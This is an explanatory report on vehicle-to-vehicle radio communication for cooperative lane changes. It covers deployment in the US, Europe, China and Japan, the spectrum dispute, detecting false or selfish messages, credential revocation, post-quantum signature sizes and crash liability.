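Roadside units remove the need for a second connected car in some situations. If a roadworks trailer broadcasts a lane closure, an approaching car needs only its own radio to prepare for the merge. The benefit then grows with *p* instead of *p*². A roadside unit with cameras can also report unconnected vehicles near a merge. According to Volkswagen Group's *A milestone for greater road safety*, Germany's motorway operator has put radios on over 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has roadside units throughout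 its motorway network.

Connected vehicles can help drivers whose cars lack communication radios. GAO's *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a transport agency that collected data on ice and other hazards from a small fleet with radios. The agency then displayed warnings on electronic signs that every driver could read. The same method could warn drivers about a blocked lane, but it couldn't coordinate a gap between two cars.

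Roadside units cover only part of the road along which they are installed. GAO cites about 2,300 units along 20,000 km of road in the European Union, an average of one every 9 km, and gives the range of the older radios as 300 to 500 m. Even if every unit reached 500 m in both directions, together they would cover only about 2,300 km. This matters less for lane changes at known bottlenecks, such as motorway entrances, than for those in open traffic.

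Reserving a lane for connected vehicles raises their share in that lane to 100%, so a connected host entering it always has a connected follower. However, this can crowd the other lanes. If 10% of the vehicles on a three-lane road are connected and have one lane to themselves, the other 90% must use the remaining two, and traffic in each of those rises by about a third. Mu and colleagues note that some researchers propose letting other vehicles use the reserved lane if they give way, but unconnected vehicles could then break up groups of connected ones.

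Fleets offer a similar advantage without a special lane. A freight company that fits radios to two trucks on the same route guarantees that each has a partner, regardless of how many other vehicles have radios. Cooperation with other vehicles would still be rare, but when both trucks need to move left, the rear one can change lanes first, using an ordinary gap, and then hold back to make room for the one in front.

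### Why so few American cars have radios

In 1999, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use, reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for vehicle radios. It did not adopt detailed rules until 2003, and carmakers did not reach an agreement with satellite companies that used the same frequencies until 2008. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) tested the older radio technology, DSRC, in 2,800 vehicles in Michigan between 2012 and 2014.

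In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring radios in all new cars and light trucks. According to Miller Canfield's *NHTSA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Vehicle-To-Vehicle Communications* (2023), manufacturers could have used DSRC or another technology able to communicate with it. NHTSA estimated that if 90% of passenger vehicles and 80% of traffic signals had radios, they could prevent about half a million crashes and save more than 1,000 lives a year.

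General Motors built about 25,000 Cadillacs with DSRC between 2017 and 2019 without waiting for the rule, then stopped because the future of the spectrum was uncertain. Toyota paused its own plans in 2019 for similar reasons. The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles, so the Cadillacs made up about one in 11,000.

As carmakers had feared, the FCC opened 45 of the 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses in November 2020. It kept the other 30 MHz for vehicles but required them to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. Transport groups sued, but a federal court upheld the decision in August 2022.

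NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023. ASA's *NHTSA Withdraws Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications Regulatory Proposal* quotes the agency as still seeing "tremendous promise" in V2X. But NHTSA could not reasonably revise the proposal at that time because of the new radio technology and spectrum rules.

The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) set the technical rules for C-V2X four years after the decision to require it. The rules took effect on February 11, 2025, and the FCC has issued no new DSRC licenses since then. Existing DSRC roadside units must stop operating on December 14, 2026. The FCC is more flexible about DSRC radios in cars because it expects that few will remain in use and that they will have almost nothing to communicate with.

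Little equipment will have to change in the switch from DSRC to C-V2X. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) counts 124 active license holders and describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse." The larger effect of the switch is delay. DOT told GAO that its work on DSRC had reached the last of five phases, nationwide deployment, by November 2020. But in September 2022, its work on C-V2X was still in the second phase, research and development.

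### Europe, China and Japan

Europe has far more connected cars, mainly because Volkswagen installed ITS-G5 radios in popular models without waiting for a legal requirement. Volkswagen announced in October 2025 that it had built more than two million such cars for Europe (*A milestone for greater road safety*). *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, puts the number at 2.3 million. In April 2026, a Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today gave a total of 2.5 million vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units.

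GAO reported over two million equipped Volkswagens for 2022, based on a company estimate of 500,000 Golfs a year. That total was probably too high, since Volkswagen celebrated the two-millionth such car three years later.

The European Union alone has roughly 250 million cars, so 2.5 million connected cars are at most about 1% of the total. A connected car changing lanes in Europe therefore has about a 1% chance that the follower in the next lane can receive its messages, and about one random pair in 10,000 can communicate. Even those pairs can't negotiate a lane change, so the penetration rate for negotiated lane changes is effectively zero. Volkswagen's system only warns drivers of hazards, and Europe has no finished standard for requesting room.

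China chose C-V2X early. GAO cites a 2020 government strategy to install it in half of all new vehicles by 2025 and a count of nearly 7,000 roadside units. The share of new vehicles is a target, so it is little evidence of how many cars have radios today. Boban and colleagues noted in 2026 that no market had seen massive deployment, which suggests that China missed its target.

Unlike Volkswagen, Japan started with the roads. GAO reports that the country had nearly 60,000 roadside units and about 240,000 vehicles with radios as of 2021, or roughly one unit for every four vehicles. The roadside units let a driver receive road information even when no other car nearby is connected, but they do little to help cars agree on lane changes.

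### The first-buyer problem

The first person to buy a car with a V2X radio pays the full price and has no other car to cooperate with. Each later buyer makes the existing radios more useful but isn't paid for it. It therefore makes sense for each buyer to wait, even if everyone would be better off once most cars had radios.

The simulations of intent sharing suggest that an early buyer would gain little. When every vehicle was connected, each one attempted about eight negotiated lane changes an hour in dense traffic. If a vehicle made requests at the same rate when only 1% of vehicles were connected, it would reach one able to answer about once every 12 hours of motorway driving. At 10%, it would reach one about every 75 minutes. Many of the requests that reached a connected vehicle would still fail for the reasons described earlier.

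Carmakers face the same problem on a larger scale. At the session covered by Traffic Technology Today, another speaker said, "As long as we don't have a real business case, no one is interested." A large manufacturer can partly solve this by installing radios in enough cars that they regularly meet each other, as Volkswagen has done. Offering functions that need only a roadside unit also helps, since these work even for the first buyer.

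A legal requirement would solve the problem more directly, because each manufacturer would know that its competitors also had to install radios. Adoption would still be slow, because old cars stay on the road for years. GAO puts the average age of American cars at about 12 years, so if every new car had a radio, it would take roughly that long for half of all cars to have one. Only a quarter of random pairs of cars could then cooperate. In its earlier plans, DOT did not expect nationwide deployment until 2040.

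The change of technology also made early buyers' equipment in the United States obsolete. Utah's transport department argued that the companies profiting from the new Wi-Fi spectrum should pay to replace the equipment. The FCC refused, partly because license holders don't own their frequencies and partly because it saw no practical way to collect the money from Wi-Fi users. This may make states and carmakers more cautious about buying early again.

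### Incompatible radios

When connected vehicles use two incompatible types of radio, fewer pairs can communicate than the overall share of connected vehicles suggests. If a share *a* of vehicles has one type and a share *b* has the other, the probability that a random pair can communicate is *a*² + *b*². For example, if half of all vehicles have radios, split equally between the two types, only 12.5% of pairs can communicate, compared with 25% if all the radios were compatible. For a vehicle with a radio, the chance that a random other vehicle can communicate with it also falls by half, from 50% to 25%.

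In Europe, a carmaker that chose C-V2X would start with almost no other cars to communicate with, because its cars could not exchange messages with the 2.5 million connected cars already on the road. It could install both C-V2X and the type those cars use, at extra cost. A roadside unit with both types could also relay messages between the two, but only within its range and with some added delay. The Toyota engineer named backward compatibility as one of his priorities for new systems.

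The United States avoids a lasting split between DSRC and C-V2X by ending DSRC, which few cars there used. It could still end up with two versions of C-V2X. Autotalks, which makes V2X chips, told the FCC that successive versions of the standard can't communicate with each other. The Institute of Transportation Engineers expected the 5G version to complement the 4G one, with both remaining in use. The FCC chose not to require a particular version and expects the industry to keep all equipment compatible. If carmakers fail to agree, the first-buyer problem will return with each new generation of radios.

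### The dispute over cost and spectrum

Critics of V2X argue that its supporters already had enough opportunity to deliver it. DOT estimated total American investment in the technology at more than $2.7 billion by March 2020, including about $804 million in direct federal spending. The FCC found that the promised services had not materialized after 20 years and that other frequencies or technologies could provide, or already provided, many of the safety features. It valued the benefits of opening the 45 MHz of spectrum to Wi-Fi at about $17.2 billion between 2023 and 2025.

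Two consumer groups, New America's Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, added that carmakers might sell commercial services over spectrum reserved for safety. An association of wireless companies asked why carmakers wanted to use the 30 MHz for other purposes if they considered it too little for safety.

Supporters reply that the FCC helped keep deployment low. DOT officials trace much of the delay to 2013, when the FCC made the spectrum's future uncertain by asking for comments on sharing it with Wi-Fi. In 2020, the carmakers' association offered to install 5 million radios by 2025 if the FCC preserved all 75 MHz. That would have been 200 times the number of connected Cadillacs, but still less than 2% of American vehicles.

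DOT estimated the future benefits of V2X at over $800 billion, including savings on medical care, insurance and emergency services. The FCC rejected part of this estimate because DOT had counted harm from crashes that it had not specifically tied to the change in spectrum. GAO did not assess either agency's calculation.

The two sums are hard to compare. The FCC's covers three years of Wi-Fi use, and many people already had Wi-Fi devices. DOT's depends on a technology that hardly any cars had and that would take decades to spread. DOT's sum also covers all uses of V2X, and lane changes account for less than 2% of American road deaths. Spending on V2X therefore has to be justified mainly by its other uses, with cooperative lane changes as an added benefit once cars have radios.

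The reduced spectrum may also prevent that addition. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned the FCC that advanced uses, including maneuver messages, "will likely be lost." A working group of ITS America, an industry association, similarly expected forward-collision and emergency-vehicle warnings to fit into 30 MHz, but not coordinated lane changes by several automated vehicles. Carmakers asked for another 40 MHz. The FCC refused, saying that 30 MHz was enough for basic safety services and that the industry should first test how much it could do with that amount.

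The amount of spectrum needed for lane changes depends largely on how often cars send their plans. Occasional requests and replies might fit into 30 MHz even if constant sharing of detailed plans doesn't. The simulations of message rates in the previous section don't establish how much spectrum American C-V2X would need, because they used Wi-Fi-based radios.

A message's priority could matter as much as the channel's capacity. The FCC's rules give messages that protect life precedence over all others. A car stuck behind a slow truck asks for room mainly to save time, so its request would probably rank below a collision warning. As more cars get radios, a car that wants to change lanes will find more partners, but it will also share the channel with more messages that take precedence over its own.

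## What happens when messages are false, mistaken or self-serving

Each additional partner in a lane change is also another sender whose messages may be wrong. V2X security can establish that an authorized radio sent a message, but not that the message is true, and a safe lane change depends on both.

### How a car checks who sent a message

A V2X radio signs each message with a private key. Receivers check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. The public key comes in a certificate from a trusted authority, which confirms that the key belongs to an enrolled radio. The certificate also limits how long the key is valid and which kinds of message the sender may send, so an ordinary car, for example, can't issue the binding instructions that a police car can.

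*Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that American rules require a car to sign every status message. Every fifth message carries the full certificate, and the others carry an 8-byte reference to it. At ten messages a second, a car that has just come into range may have to wait 0.4 seconds for the certificate before it can check the sender's messages, or longer if the message carrying the certificate is lost.

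If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a receiver could track it. Cars therefore use temporary certificates called pseudonyms and change them regularly. They use a long-term credential to obtain new pseudonyms. In the American design, described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), several organizations share the work of issuing pseudonyms, which makes it harder for any one of them to track a car.

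A valid signature shows that an enrolled radio sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. But Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* that an authorized sender can still report a false position or speed. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) calls false or misleading messages "misbehaviour", whether the sender is malicious or faulty.

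### An honest car in the wrong lane

Suppose a follower is in the host's target lane, but its satellite receiver places it 3.5 m too far to the left. Its messages therefore report it one lane over, so the target lane looks empty. The messages all carry valid signatures, and the follower's software may not detect the error.

ETSI divides the checks a receiver can make into five classes. The examples here apply them to lane changes.

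| What the receiver compares the message with | Example of an error it could detect |
|---|---|
| Plausible values | A speed no car can reach |
| The sender's earlier messages of the same type | A position that jumps 20 m in a tenth of a second |
| A map and other local knowledge | A planned path in a lane that doesn't exist |
| The receiver's own sensors | A car reported where the radar detects empty road |
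| Other message types or other senders | A planned path that contradicts the sender's status messages |

The first two checks would miss the follower's error because the follower's speed is normal and its position changes smoothly. The map check would miss it too, because the reported lane exists. The host's own sensors could reveal the error only if they have a clear view of the follower. If a truck blocks that view, the host needs a sensor-sharing message from a third car that can detect the follower.

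The host vehicle would then have two conflicting reports and might be unable to determine which is correct. The safe response is to treat both positions as occupied and wait, so a faulty receiver can block a lane change even when the checks work.

ETSI also assumes that cars check their own messages before sending them. This helps guard against faults, since a car can compare its satellite position with the lane markings its cameras detect, but it does not protect against someone who deliberately sends false messages.

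### Invented vehicles, gaps and intentions

A malicious sender could report a vehicle that doesn't exist, offer a gap that isn't there, or broadcast a plan it won't follow. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016) argues that false messages do no real harm in cooperative maneuvers if the receiving car can safely fall back on driving without cooperation, but create a safety problem if it can't.

In the earlier example, the follower broadcasts that it will hold its speed but then accelerates, and mild braking is still enough to avoid a crash. The host's sensors measured the starting gap, so one false plan can use up only part of the safety margin. If the host had also relied on messages for the follower's position, there might have been no gap.

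Using messages only as an additional check, as described earlier, would be a strong defense. A false message could then delay a lane change by reporting a vehicle that isn't there, but it could not cause one by reporting a gap that doesn't exist. This approach would also lose most of the mobility that V2X was supposed to add.

Gaber and colleagues built a simulation to trace how false messages change driving. It included 76 attack types in nine groups, covering status and hazard messages. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 20% were attackers, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages. Every group of attacks led to requests to change speed. In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then affected another car through its own truthful status message. Checking each sender's honesty would not have stopped this second effect.

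The simulation shows how false messages can spread through traffic, but not how often they would cause crashes on real roads. One attacker in every five vehicles is an extreme assumption. The researchers also switched off the simulator's usual safe-speed check while a car was following message-based commands, so the car had less protection than one that also relies on its sensors. The attacks did not include maneuver messages.

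*V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* identified 16 possible attacks on SAE's system for exchanging maneuver messages, eight of them high-risk. One danger is that a sender could make separate agreements with two cars that bring them to the same place at the same time. Each agreement looks reasonable on its own, so neither car can detect the conflict unless it learns of the other's agreement or its sensors detect the other car in time. Most of the suggested defenses need information from honest vehicles nearby or from the car's own sensors.

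### Why false plans are hard to detect

A reported position is right or wrong when a car sends it, but a plan can be reported accurately and still not be carried out. In simulations of dense traffic, about a fifth of lane-change attempts failed even when cars shared their intentions, so a failed agreement is weak evidence that either car sent deliberately false information.

Repeated failures would be better evidence of dishonesty than a single failure. If an honest car fails in 20% of its agreements, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.8%, assuming the failures are independent. But two cars on a motorway rarely negotiate three times, and a change of pseudonym makes it harder to link a car's failures.

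Refusals are also hard to judge. The 2022 assessment suggests checking whether a car repeatedly declines requests within a short period, such as 5 seconds. In dense traffic, this check could flag many honest vehicles that are busy with another maneuver. Broadcasting the maneuver's deadline, as proposed for the 2024 reference design, would reduce these false alarms.

Most detection research uses status messages. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on the public VeReMi dataset, using false positions, random speeds and deliberately delayed messages. No study appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for false intent or maneuver messages. Rates for status messages would be a poor substitute, because a vehicle can report its position and speed accurately while sending a false plan.

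Gaber and colleagues note that VeReMi is also limited because researchers run their detectors on recorded messages. The traffic can't react, so the results don't show whether a detector would have stopped a car from making an unsafe maneuver.

False alarms would matter a great deal because dishonest senders are probably rare. Suppose one car in 1,000 sends false plans, and a detector catches 95% of these cars but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 cars, it would flag 95 dishonest cars and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged cars would be honest. This evidence might justify ignoring a flagged car's messages for a few seconds, but not banning the car from the network.

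### Reporting and revoking a sender

A car that detects a suspicious message can report it to a central misbehavior authority. ETSI requires the report to include the original message so that the authority can check the evidence itself. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a comparable report format.

Reporting a sender is far too slow to protect the lane change in progress and can only protect cars that meet that sender later. The reporting car sends its report when it next has a suitable connection, which may be at home or in a repair shop, and doesn't wait for a decision.

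Standards for checking maneuver messages are also less developed than those for status and hazard messages. ETSI's 2022 draft had no checks specific to maneuver messages. The January 2026 version has dedicated report formats for status and hazard messages but still none for maneuver messages, although ETSI requires the design to allow for new checks.

If the authority decides that a sender is dangerous, it can revoke the sender's credentials. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, compare the two main methods. The American system distributes lists of revoked certificates, and each car ignores messages signed with a listed certificate. The lists grow over time, and every car needs an up-to-date copy. A single entry can cover all of a car's pseudonyms, which shortens the list but makes messages slower to check.

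In Europe, the authority stops issuing new pseudonym certificates to a revoked car and lets the old ones expire. Because these certificates can last for weeks, a car can keep sending false messages long after the authority has identified it. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this period, but other cars would have to download new certificates more often.

Scopelliti and colleagues propose putting the credentials in a secure component that deletes them when the authority orders it to. They proved mathematically that revocation takes effect within a fixed time, even if an attacker who controls the rest of the car blocks or delays the order. The proof assumes the secure component is intact. It also covers only the time after the decision to revoke, so the scheme can't make up for slow or mistaken detection.

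### Asking for room without needing it

A selfish sender may report its position and plans truthfully and still leave others worse off. In the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, a host vehicle can ask for room for its own benefit without showing that its gain is larger than the other driver's loss.

A single request delays the remote vehicle only slightly. Suppose the vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² for 1 second, holds its lower speed for another 7 seconds and then accelerates at 1.5 m/s². It ends up about 16 m, or roughly half a second, behind where it would have been. In the simulations of dense traffic with intent sharing, each vehicle made about eight requests an hour. If each also received eight, it would lose at most about 4 seconds an hour.

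This leaves out the vehicles behind, which may have to slow down too. It also assumes that every vehicle asks for room about equally often. A manufacturer could program its cars to ask whenever they would gain a slight advantage and to refuse most requests from others. Its customers would save time at other drivers' expense. Other manufacturers would then have a reason to copy it, and eventually few cars would make room.

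Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that uncooperative vehicles can disrupt traffic much as attackers do. Their method coordinates traffic through a conflict area, taking into account how far each vehicle can be trusted. In simulations, it prevented collisions and reduced jams. Trust is harder to build on a motorway between vehicles that have not encountered each other before and that change their pseudonyms.

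Plausibility checks work for some requests. If a host requests room because of an obstacle, other cars may be able to confirm that the obstacle exists, but they can't confirm that a host needs the next exit or that its passengers are in a hurry. They also can't verify the cost values in ETSI's proposed maneuver message, so a manufacturer could exaggerate them.

One simple remedy is to limit how many requests a car may make. But a limit low enough to stop selfish requests could also block legitimate ones from a car stuck behind a series of obstacles. A change of pseudonym could reset the count, unless the limit were built into secure hardware in the car.

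Lin, Li and Jabari (2019), in *Pay to change lanes*, propose that the host pay the remote vehicle for making room. Suppose a lane change saves the host 10 seconds and delays the remote vehicle by half a second, and both drivers value their time at $20 an hour. The host gains about 5.6 cents and the other driver loses about 0.3 cents, so any price in between leaves both better off. Because the host has to pay, it has no reason to ask when it would gain almost nothing.

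In simulations, payments for yielding benefited the vehicles involved and slightly improved traffic at medium densities. Lin and colleagues consider the method best suited to optional lane changes. Drivers could demand an excessive price from a car in a lane that is about to end, because it has to merge. Payments would also favor wealthier drivers and wouldn't compensate the vehicles behind the one that yields. They could encourage a driver to stay next to a slow truck and wait for someone to pay. The payment system would also have to avoid linking a car's pseudonyms to its owner's bank account.

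### The cost of stronger signatures

Today's V2X signatures use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it, which would let an attacker forge messages from any enrolled car. Abrar and colleagues expect new vehicles to stay in use for nearly 15 years and roadside units for up to 20, so equipment sold now may have to switch to post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand such a computer.

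These signatures are much larger. The core safety data in an American status message is only 39 bytes. The table gives Abrar and colleagues' estimates of the complete signed message's size in bytes.

| Signature method | Signature | Message without certificate | Message with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 (current) | 64 | 139 | 301 |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 741 | 1,735 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2,495 | 3,904 |

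The American C-V2X radio profile allows at most 2,481 bytes in a single transmission. Even without a certificate, a message signed with ML-DSA-44 is 14 bytes too long. Falcon-512 was the only post-quantum signature method in the study that fit.

Abrar and colleagues then simulated a city intersection where a roadside unit received the messages. With a clear line of sight, at least 90% of messages signed with ECDSA arrived at densities up to 30 vehicles per kilometer. Messages signed with Falcon-512 reached that rate only at 10 vehicles per kilometer, the lightest traffic tested. Neither reached 90% when buildings blocked the signal. Average latency with Falcon-512 stayed near 52 milliseconds, so the problem was lost messages, not the time needed to calculate signatures.

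Part of the loss occurs because cars usually reserve only enough radio capacity for a Falcon message without a certificate, so a message with a certificate has to be sent in two parts. If each part has a 90% chance of arriving, the whole message has only an 81% chance. The simulation did not use the retransmissions that the radio standard allows. These might recover some of the lost messages but would add to the channel load.

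The estimate for Falcon may also be too low, because it allows only 105 bytes for the rest of the certificate besides the car's public key, too few to hold a Falcon signature from the issuing authority. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) puts a European status message with Falcon-512 and a certificate at 2,765 bytes, which would exceed the American limit.

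That study proposes a more compact method using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a sender holds a valid secret without revealing it. For ML-DSA-44, the method reduces the message from 6,516 bytes to 1,644. The smaller message would fit within the American limit but is still more than five times the size of today's 301-byte message. Cars would also have to create and check the proofs fast enough to keep up with traffic.

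Another option is a hybrid certificate, which the authority signs with a post-quantum method while the car keeps its smaller elliptic-curve key. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) finds that only the combination of Falcon-512 and ECDSA P-256 is currently small enough for V2V communication. This would protect the certificate from forgery, but an attacker who broke the car's own key while the certificate was valid could still forge the car's messages.

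Switching from ECDSA to Falcon-512 would increase the size of maneuver messages proportionally less than that of status messages, because maneuver messages are already longer. With the same overhead as a status message, a message containing 600 bytes of planned and desired paths would grow from 700 bytes to about 1,300, nearly doubling, while a status message without a certificate becomes more than five times as long. But the two may share a channel, and larger status messages would then leave less capacity for negotiating maneuvers.

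### Who answers for a crash

Suppose a following vehicle signals that it will make room, the host vehicle moves over, and the follower then speeds up and hits it. The follower didn't do what it signaled, but relying on that signal was the host's decision.

Current technical rules place most of the duty on the vehicle that acts on a message. In its 2024 study of maneuver coordination, ETSI makes each receiving vehicle responsible for checking that a request is consistent and plausible, then accepting or refusing it. The vehicle can refuse even most instructions from a roadside unit, though it may have to record its reason. UN Regulation 157 similarly requires the automated car to assess the target lane and avoid foreseeable collisions.

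Neither document sets out who pays compensation, because ETSI's study isn't binding and Regulation 157 sets conditions for approving vehicles. Compensation depends on national law and on what each car could have detected. If the host's sensors showed the follower closing in and the host carried on changing lanes, its manufacturer would have a weak defense. If the follower's satellite receiver was faulty and a truck hid the follower from the host, more of the blame would seem to lie with the follower's owner or manufacturer. Blame would be clearest if the sender had lied deliberately, provided investigators could find the sender.

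Signatures help when a message is false, mistaken or self-serving because the sender can't easily deny having sent it. Cars would have to store the messages they relied on and their own sensor data from the same moments. ETSI's study suggests that vehicles and roadside units may need to record why a cooperative maneuver stopped.

Pseudonyms make the sender of a false message harder to identify. ETSI requires that the misbehavior authority be unable to link a reported car's temporary identity to its permanent one. This matters little if the sender was involved in a crash, but a third car that sent a false message may drive away. Finding its owner would require a legal procedure for combining records that the system deliberately keeps apart.

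How courts divide liability will also affect how much cars cooperate. If manufacturers have to pay whenever their cars wrongly rely on a message, they have good reason to program the cars to accept only gaps that their own sensors confirm. They also have good reason to limit the maneuvers their cars agree to if they have to pay whenever a car fails to carry one out.
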